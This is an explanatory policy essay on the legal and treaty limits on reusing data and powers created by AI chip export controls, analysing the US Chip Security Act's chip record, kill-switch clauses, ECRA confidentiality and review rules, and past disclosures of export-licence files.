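# Legal and treaty limits on reusing data and powers from AI chip governance

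## What chip governance collects and enables, and the kinds of legal limit

AI chip governance is the set of rules by which governments track, license and restrict the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The rules give officials data about where the chips are, who owns or rents them and sometimes what they compute. They also give officials powers over the people who hold the chips. Both the data and the powers can serve other purposes. A list of data centres that an export agency compiled to catch smugglers would also help a spy service pick targets, and a trade negotiator could use the agency's power to refuse licences as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Secondary use means using data or a power for a purpose other than the one that justified it. The legal question is which statutes or treaties restrict it.

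Governments regulate chips because they are easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. A chip is a physical object, and very few companies can make advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule can therefore target these chips without covering phones and laptops.

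The United States restricts exports of these chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, which are hard to enforce because a chip can leave the country legally and then change hands. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines that had already gone, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Some researchers also want to use chip tracking to check whether states comply with a future treaty on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) catalogues the methods that published proposals for such agreements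 rely on.

### Four ways to track a chip

Location verification checks that a chip is where its licence allows. An inspector can visit, the company can declare the location in writing, or the chip can reply to timed signals. The Chip Security Act, a US bill still under negotiation in November 2026, would accept any of these, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Workload measurement goes further and checks what the chip is doing.

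An on-site audit to count chips also collects information about the facility and its staff. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first uploads its export licence, a statement of intended use, an inventory with serial numbers, a facility layout or rack map, shipping logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. During the visit, inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers, take time-stamped, geotagged photographs of the racks, and save screenshots of the inventory records. All of this goes into a database that BIS would manage. Audits are slow and labour-intensive, so nobody proposes them as the only check.

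A company attestation is a signed statement about where chips are and what they are for. (A chip also "attests" when it signs a message with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that the message came from that particular chip.) Company attestations mostly provide names. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including whether Chinese companies own those customers directly or indirectly (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Renting a chip from across a border therefore now leaves a record, even though no hardware moves.

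Timed signals can show roughly where a chip is. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back after *t* seconds, the chip is within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal travelled through glass fibre, where light is roughly a third slower. Each server's measurement defines a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap, which is usually enough to identify a region but not a street address.

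An owner who delays the replies only makes the circles bigger, which a regulator can treat as suspicious. Private fibre lines are a bigger problem, because they cut the normal delays of internet traffic and make a chip look closer to a server than it is. A stolen key would also let another chip answer in its place, and the method can't locate chips while they are in a crate or a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald put the yearly cost of a server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million, which is small for this industry. They rate the access it requires as "not invasive", against "invasive" for an on-site inspection. That rating is fair for access to the building but less fair for the data collected, since an hourly signal would build up a more detailed log than yearly visits could.

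Workload measurement is still mostly at the research stage. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into three kinds. Compute accounting is a signed count of how much calculation a chip has done. Workload classification distinguishes AI work from other work, or training a model from using it, by signs such as the number of chips working together, steady high utilisation and the pattern of traffic between chips. Detailed verification tests a property of the model or its training data, such as whether the data contain material relevant to building weapons.

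### What the data could reveal

Chip telemetry is data that a chip or its operator reports about the chip, such as its location, identity, status or workload. The table lists kinds of chip data roughly from least to most sensitive, though the order depends on who owns the chips.

| Data | What an intelligence service could learn | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Country of location | Roughly how much computing power a state has | Little that sales figures do not already show |
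| Site, floor plan, rack layout | Where to point a satellite, place a wiretap or, in a war, aim a missile | The size and timing of an expansion |
| Serial numbers, owners, quantities | Which ministries and shell companies buy chips, and through whom | Suppliers and buying habits |
| Customers who rent the chips | Which firms or armed forces depend on which data centre | A client list |
| Status: utilisation, power draw, faults, firmware version | When a large project begins, and which machines run outdated software | Idle capacity and running costs |
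| Workload: amount and type of computation, properties of the model or data | Whether a state is training a military model, and how big | How a rival trains its models |

The country where chips are located may be a secret for a defence ministry, though it is hardly one for a commercial cloud company. O'Gara and colleagues single out government and military chips as the hard case because computing hardware is already a major target of espionage. They also warn that if developers fear monitoring will leak their methods to competitors, they may rush to stay ahead of the leak, worsening the race that monitoring was meant to ease.

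The status row deserves the most attention because that data is already being collected. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, offers a service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on each server streams readings on utilisation, temperature, power, memory bandwidth and the links between chips to a cloud portal. The program cannot change how a machine runs. But utilisation and traffic between chips are among the signs that O'Gara and colleagues list for recognising a large training run. A patient analyst could probably learn a good deal about workloads from a year of such readings, even if nobody had collected them for that purpose.

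### The powers

A rule that deletes data does nothing to a power, so the powers need a list of their own.

The power to inspect lets officials enter a building, where they also see whatever else is in the room. Using this power abroad generally depends on the host government's cooperation.

The power to demand records can work without a visit. Under the November 2026 rule, if a data centre refuses to hand over information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Refusing therefore puts the data centre's own supply at risk. BIS does not have to compel the data centre, because the supplier will ask for the information.

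Licensing decides who gets chips and on what terms. The same rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. It also covers chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer. An official who can refuse a licence can also demand something in return for granting it, including something unrelated to smuggling.

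The power to disable chips is still a proposal. In what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a regulator would issue a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. A meter inside the chip would count down that amount, and at zero the chip would stop or slow until it received a new key. Intel already sells something similar, in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor they own. NVIDIA has stated that its AI chips contain no kill switches, and the Chip Security Act would not require any. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors that bill, plans a stricter one for next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Misuse of this power would do harm faster than misuse of any of the others. A government that held the keys could slow an ally's data centres during a tariff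 dispute without reading any data.

### Secondary use is not always abuse

Avellar and Grunewald hope that methods built for export controls will one day help monitor international agreements on AI. This would be a secondary use that many people who distrust surveillance would welcome. Measurements of computation could also help track AI's environmental impact.

Fleet Intelligence itself went from a maintenance tool to an enforcement tool in about a year. NVIDIA first described it as optional, customer-installed software for keeping machines running. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that some overseas cloud providers must use it so that the identity and location of their chips can be verified for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. People who want smuggling stopped will call the change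 overdue, but customers who accepted the tool to catch overheating may disagree.

Hardly anyone would publicly defend the uses at the other end, such as passing a foreign company's utilisation figures to a domestic rival. People disagree in good faith about many uses in between, such as the police finding evidence of an unrelated fraud in the customer records, or a government using the chips as leverage for a trade deal that its voters want. A secondary use is not necessarily wrong, but the original justification doesn't cover it, so somebody has to supply another.

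Even welcome reuse can discourage people from cooperating in the first place if they expect it. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door that let agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority. O'Gara and colleagues recount that it was never widely adopted because of fears about privacy and about flaws in the technology. They also note that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much chip monitoring would add. That is a reasonable answer for ordinary citizens, few of whom own large numbers of AI chips, but a weaker one for the companies and foreign states that do.

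### Secrecy and purpose

Suppose a statute says, "The Secretary shall not disclose chip information to any person outside the Government." This clause restricts disclosure to outsiders but not sharing within government. The export agency could send five years of location logs to an intelligence service, which could use them to decide which foreign data centre to break into. The agency could also share the logs with trade officials and the police without breaching the clause.

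This is a confidentiality rule, which bars disclosure to outsiders but need not restrict what the holder does with the data. A purpose limit restricts the holder's own use to named purposes. If the clause instead said that the Government "shall use chip information only to determine whether a chip has left its authorised destination", the intelligence service's use of the logs would be unlawful even if nothing were disclosed to outsiders.

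Whether a chip owner needs a confidentiality rule or a purpose limit depends on whom it fears. Confidentiality can be enough for a company worried about competitors, but it gives almost no protection to a foreign ministry worried about American espionage, because the rule restricts disclosure outside the American government and American spy agencies are part of that government. A confidentiality rule also doesn't limit the use of powers, since an official can misuse a licence or a shut-off key without disclosing anything. A purpose limit can cover powers as well as data if it is written to include both.

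Engineers can also reduce the data available for reuse by designing chips that give an auditor a yes or no instead of the underlying data, or that enforce a rule themselves and report nothing. But audits, attestations and timed signals all collect some information, and legal rules have to govern what happens to it.

### Six points of comparison

The limits in laws on bank transfers, treaties on chemical weapons and rules on chips can be compared on six points.

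Permitted purpose is what the text allows officials to do with the data or the power. The breadth of a purpose limit matters as much as its existence, because a clause that permits use "for national security" is formally a purpose limit but forbids very little.

Access concerns who may see the data or use the power, including other agencies, foreign partners and private firms. Private firms are important in the timed-signal proposals because the chip manufacturers would run the landmark servers and hold the first copy of the results. Several parts of government can also have an interest. BIS (2026), for example, attributed its November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In inspections, access also includes how much the inspector may see. Under managed access, the inspected party may shield sensitive items while still showing that it complies.

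A retention limit requires data to be deleted after a stated time. Without one, daily location logs that each show where some chips are can add up over several years to a record of a country's whole build-up.

Oversight concerns who checks the agency, and whether they can see the actual records or only the agency's description of them. Courts, legislatures, internal inspectors and the other parties to a treaty can all do this, but they differ greatly in their access and their willingness to challenge the agency.

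Exceptions are provisions in the legal text itself that allow a limit to be set aside. The national-interest exception deserves the most attention. It lets a named official or body lift a protection by finding that the national interest requires it. If the same official both wants the data and makes the finding, the protection depends largely on that official's restraint.

Consequences of breach include both the penalties set out in the text and what happened when someone broke the rule: a prosecution, a court order to delete, compensation, a state that stopped admitting inspectors, or nothing. They depend more on oversight than on any penalty in the statute, because a company whose photographs ended up in the wrong file will usually have no way of knowing, and it cannot sue over a misuse it never hears about.

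## What the Chip Security Act would let the US government record and require

The Chip Security Act would make the US Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them to China or another embargoed country. The mechanism can be a device, software or routine inspections. The bill would also let the Secretary keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. This record matters more for secondary use than the mechanism does, although most of the public argument has been about the mechanism. The wording of the record provision stayed the same from the first bills of May 2025 to the longest version of June 2026.

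### How the text changed, and where it stands

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The House text matches Cotton's nearly word for word, though only Cotton's gives the Secretary of Defense a part in choosing later mechanisms. In August 2025 Huizenga redrafted the bill as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, hoping to attach it to that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sponsors often add other measures to this bill because Congress nearly always passes it.

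The bill did not become law that year. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to the Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. For the next defence bill, Huizenga then wrote a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. It is the most detailed version and is called "the June amendment" below.

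A July newsletter item, reproduced in the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026), forecast that the managers of the Senate's defence bill would add the Act to it. By November they had added it, along with a bill on congressional review of chip exports and another on chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Reporters described the aims of the Senate's version but not its wording. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review's November summary of the Act listed inspections, company attestations and location pings as acceptable mechanisms. That list is in the 2026 texts but not in Cotton's bill, so the negotiators were probably working from something close to the June amendment.

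The bill's fate was still undecided at the start of December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, an endorsement that Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays as significant. The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass as high as 65%. His guess covers a group of bills, so it is of little use for predicting which parts of this bill's wording would survive.

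### The record, and the power to fill it

Under the June amendment, the Secretary of Commerce may verify who owns a covered chip and where it is, in any manner the Secretary thinks appropriate. The Secretary may also "maintain a record" of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". Officials could add a chip to the record without suspecting anything about it. The power has no start date, so Commerce could begin on the day the bill became law, well before any mechanism was in place.

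The record would cover chips for data centres outside the United States. A separate clause exempts chips in the United States from the section's requirements. The record would include an American cloud company's machines in Malaysia but not its machines in Virginia.

The text doesn't define two terms that this power depends on, "location" and "end-user". "Location" could mean a country, a street address or a position in a rack. The precision would depend on how Commerce checked, since timed signals show only the region a chip is in, while an audit shows where it sits in the building. "End-user" could mean the company that owns the racks or the customers who rent time on them. Under the second reading, the inventory of hardware would also identify those customers. Commerce's November 2026 rule already requires customer-vetting records.

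Cotton's bill let the Secretary demand information for the record only from people who held an export licence or other authorisation. The June amendment extends this power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or distributing an exported chip, among other roles. A freight company would have to answer such a demand, as would the contractor who runs the security desk at a data centre in Johor. Nvidia would too, so Commerce could fill much of its record from the company's Fleet Intelligence service without building its own tracking system.

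The wider reach makes sense because a licence holder often can't say what happened to a chip three sales later. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive conceded that computers with his company's chips have reached China, and said the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Huang also told senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation, after being obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments. A private supplier can do no more than stop selling, but under the amendment, a person who refused a lawful demand would violate the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute behind US chip controls, and would face its penalties.

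The requirements would fall more heavily on foreign operators. The amendment accepts periodic attestations in place of pings or audits, but mainly from companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries, and only if they keep continuous control of the chips from operation to disposal. A foreign operator can attest if the Secretary decides that it is reliable. Otherwise it would probably face inspections or have to let its chips be pinged by a landmark server. The government would therefore tend to hold the most detailed data on foreign owners, who have the least say in American politics.

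### Reporting a failed check

Cotton's bill would require licence holders to tell the head of BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

The June amendment let Commerce decide whether to impose the duty to notify BIS, and changed what triggers it. Commerce's final rule "may include" a requirement to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. News summaries have tended to miss this change. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer in The Standard, describes a bill that requires chipmakers to track their processors and notify the government of suspected diversion. Under the June wording, yearly audits could satisfy the tracking requirement, and Commerce might never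 impose the notification requirement.

If Commerce imposed the duty, the June rule's trigger would probably produce more data about innocent owners than Cotton's, because companies would have to report when they couldn't confirm compliance rather than when they had evidence of wrongdoing. A chip in storage or behind a broken network link can't answer a ping. The grace period for repairs would remove some of these cases, but companies would report the rest to BIS as unexplained compliance gaps.

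### What the text leaves out

The table compares the first and the latest wording on the six points used throughout.

| Point | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | None stated for the record | None stated for the record |
| Access | No rule on sharing with other agencies | No rule on sharing with other agencies; ECRA's confidentiality rule applies |
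| Retention | No limit | No limit |
| Oversight | Reports to two committees | Reports to three committees; ECRA removes most court review |
| Exceptions | None | Secretary may waive the tracking requirements |
| Consequences of breach | No penalty clause | ECRA penalties for companies; none for officials who misuse data |

The closest thing to a purpose limit is the phrase that introduces the enforcement powers. The Secretary may use them "in carrying out this subsection", and the subsection is about detecting diversion. A chip owner could reasonably argue that this bars Commerce from collecting data for an unrelated purpose. The argument is much weaker against reusing data that Commerce has already collected lawfully, because no clause ties later use to the original purpose.

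Other parts of the June amendment would give officials a reason to consult the record. Commerce would have to assess every year how competitive foreign chips are with American ones, and a record of which foreign customers use which American chips would be an obvious place to start. The Secretary of Defense would have to report every year on how the Chinese army's missile force uses AI, including how it exploits access to American chips. Neither requirement mentions the record, but nothing would stop the officials responsible from asking for it.

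Cotton's bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to consider further mechanisms to achieve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate, and to study ways of verifying what chips were computing. The June amendment dropped both requirements, so Commerce would have a weaker basis for demanding workload data, though the Secretary could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use.

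Foreign policy remains in one provision, which concerns a power rather than data. The Secretary may vary the required mechanism by region and by company in light of national security, "foreign policy objectives" and the risk of diversion. Commerce could therefore treat two countries with the same smuggling record differently. It could accept a letter from one and demand frequent audits in the other because that country's government was resisting an American trade demand, and it could cite the statute's wording in support. The Secretary can also add any country to the list of destinations of concern without having to meet any test.

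The amendment requires Commerce to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", but only when it assesses and develops "enhanced" mechanisms. The first such assessment is not due until two years after enactment, and Commerce would then have up to two more years to impose the mechanisms. The duty does not cover the first generation of mechanisms or the record. Cotton's bill had the same gap. The June amendment also adopts ECRA's confidentiality rule, but that rule is not a substitute for a limit on the purposes for which the data may be used.

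Commerce could fill some of these gaps by regulation. It must seek public comment on how companies and officials should share information securely, and must propose how the rules would work in countries that require data to stay within their borders. A data centre operator could ask in its comments for a deadline for deleting the data. But a later Secretary can withdraw any protection granted by regulation.

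A purpose limit could still allow the sharing that smuggling cases need. BIS has to pass evidence to prosecutors and depends on intelligence agencies for tips, so Congress could name those uses and forbid the rest. Setting no limit at all allows much more than a smuggling investigation needs.

### Whether the bill forbids kill switches

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a set area. Supporters claim that the bill forbids kill switches, citing its "rules of construction", which tell courts and officials how to read a statute. Under the first rule in the June amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

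The word "direct" matters because saying that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch does not, by itself, forbid the Secretary from requiring one. If Congress wanted a ban, it could write, "The Secretary may not require a kill switch under this or any other law."

The fifth item on the same list widens the gap by providing that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to limit any other enforcement authority that Commerce or another agency holds under ECRA or any other law. BIS attaches conditions to export licences under ECRA. If it made a remote shut-off a licence condition, it would be relying on that older authority, and the kill-switch clause would not prevent it. The amendment does not settle whether ECRA could support such a condition.

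The supporters' best reply is that the section's main grant of authority does not cover kill switches. An agency can require only what a statute authorizes, and this grant covers mechanisms that enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip, but a kill switch does not verify diversion. The drafting history supports this reading. Cotton's bill told the Secretary to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and to impose any mechanism that proved appropriate. The June amendment removed that study and added the kill-switch clause, and a judge who compared the two versions would see that Congress had retreated from the idea of modifying how those chips function.

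This reply is strong, but less so for the enhanced mechanisms, where the Secretary may study any method of preventing unauthorised use and then "may" require the result. Because the Secretary is permitted but not directed to require it, the clause would not squarely exclude a shut-off there, though a court could still read the clause as a sign of what Congress wanted. The reply also does not cover licence conditions. The bill does not require a kill switch and probably does not authorise one, but it does not forbid one either.

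Representative Foster, the Act's co-sponsor, seems to agree that it gives no such power, since he plans a follow-up bill that would create something close to it by requiring a licence check before a processor can connect. Under the Chip Security Act, a chip that fails a check keeps running while somebody files a report or sends an inspector, whereas under a licence to operate it would presumably stay cut off until whoever issues the licences allowed it to connect.

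The permitted grounds for refusal would then determine how the power could be used. A law that allowed refusal only for chips missing from their authorised site would limit the purpose for which a power could be used, and the present bill has no such limit. If the law instead let the issuer weigh foreign policy, as the June amendment does when it allows mechanisms to vary by region, shut-offs could still be used as leverage against owners who had not smuggled any chips.

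### Who could check the Secretary

The reply about verification depends on someone being able to bring the question before a judge. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, normally allows this. It requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider comments, and it lets an injured party ask a federal court to set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority.

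Section 1762 of ECRA exempts export controls from those parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress has long treated export decisions as close to foreign policy and intelligence, where it prefers officials to act quickly and courts to stay out. The sentence in the June amendment that brings in a confidentiality rule also applies section 1762 to the new chip powers "in the same manner and to the same extent", which removes the usual means of suing. Cotton's bill was free-standing and lacked this clause, so the ordinary rules would probably have governed at least part of it.

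If a data centre in Malaysia learned that Commerce had passed its customer list to trade negotiators, it could not ask a court to find the transfer arbitrary. It could claim a breach of the US Constitution, but foreign companies operating abroad can seldom rely on the Constitution's protections. It could also claim that Commerce acted wholly outside its powers, which courts still consider when a statute bars ordinary review. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington heard such a claim from a Chinese textile company challenging its place on an export blacklist, and found it unlikely to succeed. This kind of claim requires a clear statutory limit that the agency overstepped. The amendment sets no limit on how Commerce may use the record, so the data centre would have almost no basis for one.

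Section 1762 also weakens the amendment's repeated instructions that the Secretary consult the public "robustly". An exporter whose comments the Secretary ignored could complain to Congress but would have a hard time in court. Anyone prosecuted for defying a demand could still argue in their defense that the demand was unlawful, but most companies would rather hand over the data than risk prosecution to make that argument.

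Commerce would owe three congressional committees a report within 210 days on the mechanisms it plans to propose, then a report on enhanced mechanisms after two years and in each of the following three years. The reports must cover topics such as feasibility, cost, new vulnerabilities and possible relaxations of export controls. They must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The Act wouldn't require Commerce to report how many chips are in the record, which agencies have consulted it or why, although a committee could ask and the chair of a determined committee would probably get an answer.

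The strictest notice requirement applies to waivers. At least 30 days before waiving any requirement of the section, the Secretary must send the committees a detailed quantitative analysis. The Secretary must also have found that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that ECRA's other powers have not dealt with the spread of foreign chips that escape the rules. The waiver resembles a national-interest exception, but its main effect is to relieve companies of tracking rather than to remove a protection for their data. Commerce would not have to notify Congress before putting the data it had collected to a new use.

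### Objections to tracking, and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, however, Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could meet the tracking mandates. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, so the account rests on Foster's word.

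Nvidia's public statements have moved the same way. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* describes testimony a year later in which Huang presented the same tool as a way to help detect and prevent diversion. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, and even if it were, the June amendment accepts audits and attestations. It is still untested whether software on a server can catch a smuggler who controls the server and wants to fool the software.

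The commercial objection is stronger. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building and advertising satellites without American parts. He expects AI chip buyers to avoid American products too, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

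The satellite case is a reasonable warning, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence. They describe sales inside China, where The Standard puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue near zero, so they can't show that a buyer in Singapore would switch suppliers to avoid a location check. Cotton's bill also offered customers something in return, because officials who could see where chips were could approve larger shipments to more countries with less paperwork. The June amendment keeps a weaker form of this bargain by requiring Commerce's reports to include any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. Easier shipping doesn't resolve the concerns of a buyer who mainly worries about how the US would use the data. A limit on the purposes the data could be used for would address that worry directly, and the sponsors would give up little by adding one.

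The security objection is that attackers could study any channel through which a chip reports its position. The drafters evidently took this seriously. Both texts order an analysis of new vulnerabilities, and the June amendment adds that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Like the kill-switch clause, this does not forbid the Secretary from requiring them. The text also sets no security standard for the record, although a foreign spy who broke into it would find in one place information that would otherwise take years to assemble.

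In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no back doors. The June amendment covers exports to any foreign country, so the record would also include Chinese companies that bought licensed chips lawfully. The sponsors' usual answer, that only smugglers need worry, therefore doesn't fit China's complaint well.

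Some critics think the bill asks for too little. It requires only "periodic" inspections, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, points out that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware first. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections, and shorter deadlines. Cotton's bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification, but the June amendment gives it a year. The committee's March version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June amendment requires them only to the extent that Commerce itself recommends. Surprise visits would make smuggling harder, but they would also show inspectors more that has nothing to do with smuggling. That is a reason to settle the rules on how information from inspections may be used before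 strengthening the inspections.

### Keeping the record for a treaty

Some people who want an international agreement on AI would like the government to keep the record after it has served its original purpose. If states agreed to limit large training runs, a list of where the advanced chips had gone would be a useful baseline, and a government would have trouble reconstructing it years later. The June amendment would let the US keep and reuse its record this way, because it sets no deletion date and no purpose limit. An early deletion rule would protect chip owners from other kinds of reuse, but it would also destroy the baseline. Congress could avoid this conflict by letting Commerce keep old entries in a sealed archive that officials could open only for a ratified agreement.

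As drafted, the record would still be poorly suited to use in a treaty. ECRA's confidentiality rule would restrict sharing it with an international inspectorate or the other parties. The record would also leave out every chip in the United States, so other governments would see their own data centres listed but not those in the country with the most chips.

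## US export licensing records and the disclosures of 2021 and 2026

The June amendment would apply to its chip record the same confidentiality rule that already covers the US government's much older files on export licences. A company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad tells BIS who the buyer is, where the product will go, how many units it wants to ship and what they are worth. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has twice published confidential entries from these files, in October 2021 and on 19 November 2026. Other federal agencies can also read the files, and their access gets much less publicity.

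### Who may see a licence file

Section 1761(h) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)) requires officials to withhold from "public disclosure" information that a company submits, or that the government obtains, in connection with licence applications, recordkeeping and reporting duties, enforcement and "other operations" under the Act. This includes licence applications, the decisions on them, evidence from investigations, and information exchanged under international agreements. Officials must withhold it even if someone asks for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records.

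The Secretary of Commerce can lift the protection by determining that release is "in the national interest". The subsection does not define the phrase, and the Secretary need not give reasons or warn the company.

Either the chair or the senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can request any of the information, and Commerce must supply it. The committee and its members may not disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, can also see the information but may pass confidential material only to Congress.

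The last part of the subsection mostly encourages sharing with other agencies. Officials who obtain information relevant to export enforcement must pass it to the agencies that enforce the controls, and the President must make sure those agencies exchange whatever they need. Agencies with no enforcement role may receive licensing or enforcement information "on a case-by-case basis", and the subsection does not require them to have any particular purpose. "Case-by-case" suggests somebody at Commerce considers each request, and it may rule out a permanent bulk feed, but the text gives no grounds for refusing a request.

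Congress has given tax returns stricter protection than a chip buyer's customer list. The same paragraph leaves returns subject to section 6103 of the tax code, which forbids officials to disclose them except as that section authorises.

### How the rule came to cover only the public

Section 7(c) of the previous export statute was worded more broadly. It forbade officials to "publish or disclose" confidential information unless the head of the agency found that withholding it was contrary to the national interest. Read literally, "disclose" could include giving a file to the FBI.

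In the 1970s the American Jewish Congress asked the Commerce Department for reports that exporters had filed about requests to join the Arab boycott of Israel. Commerce refused, citing section 7(c). In *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978), reproduced by Justia, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold records under a secrecy statute only if the statute specifies particular kinds of information or leaves officials no discretion, and section 7(c) did neither.

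Congress responded with section 12(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979. For information obtained after June 1980, it protected only licensing information, and only from "public disclosure". The Secretary could still release this information in the national interest.

Two years later, the Justice Department's adviser on intelligence policy asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Commerce could routinely give export files to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. Federal agencies treat that office's opinions as binding. Larry Simms, a deputy head of the office, answered that Commerce could in the Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981).

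For most of the files, Simms relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which lets one federal agency give another any information it collected by asking ten or more people identical questions, as a licence form does. The Act makes an exception for transfers "inconsistent with any applicable law". According to the House report on the Act, a transfer is inconsistent with a law that bars disclosure to anyone outside the agency, but not with one that only bars disclosure to the public. Simms therefore had to decide which kind of law section 12(c) was.

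The text covering newer licensing files mentioned only public disclosure, which settled the question for those files. Older files were harder because section 12(c) kept the words "published or disclosed" for information obtained by June 1980. For these, Simms turned to the debates in Congress, where members had discussed business rivals. Representative Fascell had pointed out that the forms required customers' names and the prices of goods, and others had worried about foreign competitors. Simms concluded that Congress had meant to keep the information from the public, not from the rest of the government.

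Simms's reading of the newer wording is convincing. It is less convincing for the older files, which are now of interest mainly to historians. Members who said nothing about the CIA may not have thought about it, and his reading makes "disclosed" nearly redundant alongside "published".

Some information, such as evidence from a single investigation, doesn't come from standard forms. For this information, Simms relied on the Secretary's national-interest power. He reasoned that if the Secretary could release a file to the public, the Secretary could also release it to one agency, and could do so for a class of files at once. The President could order the Secretary to make such a national-interest finding, and President Carter had already done so.

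Commerce had argued that the Trade Secrets Act barred transfers between agencies. The Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Simms replied that the Paperwork Reduction Act or a national-interest finding would supply that authority.

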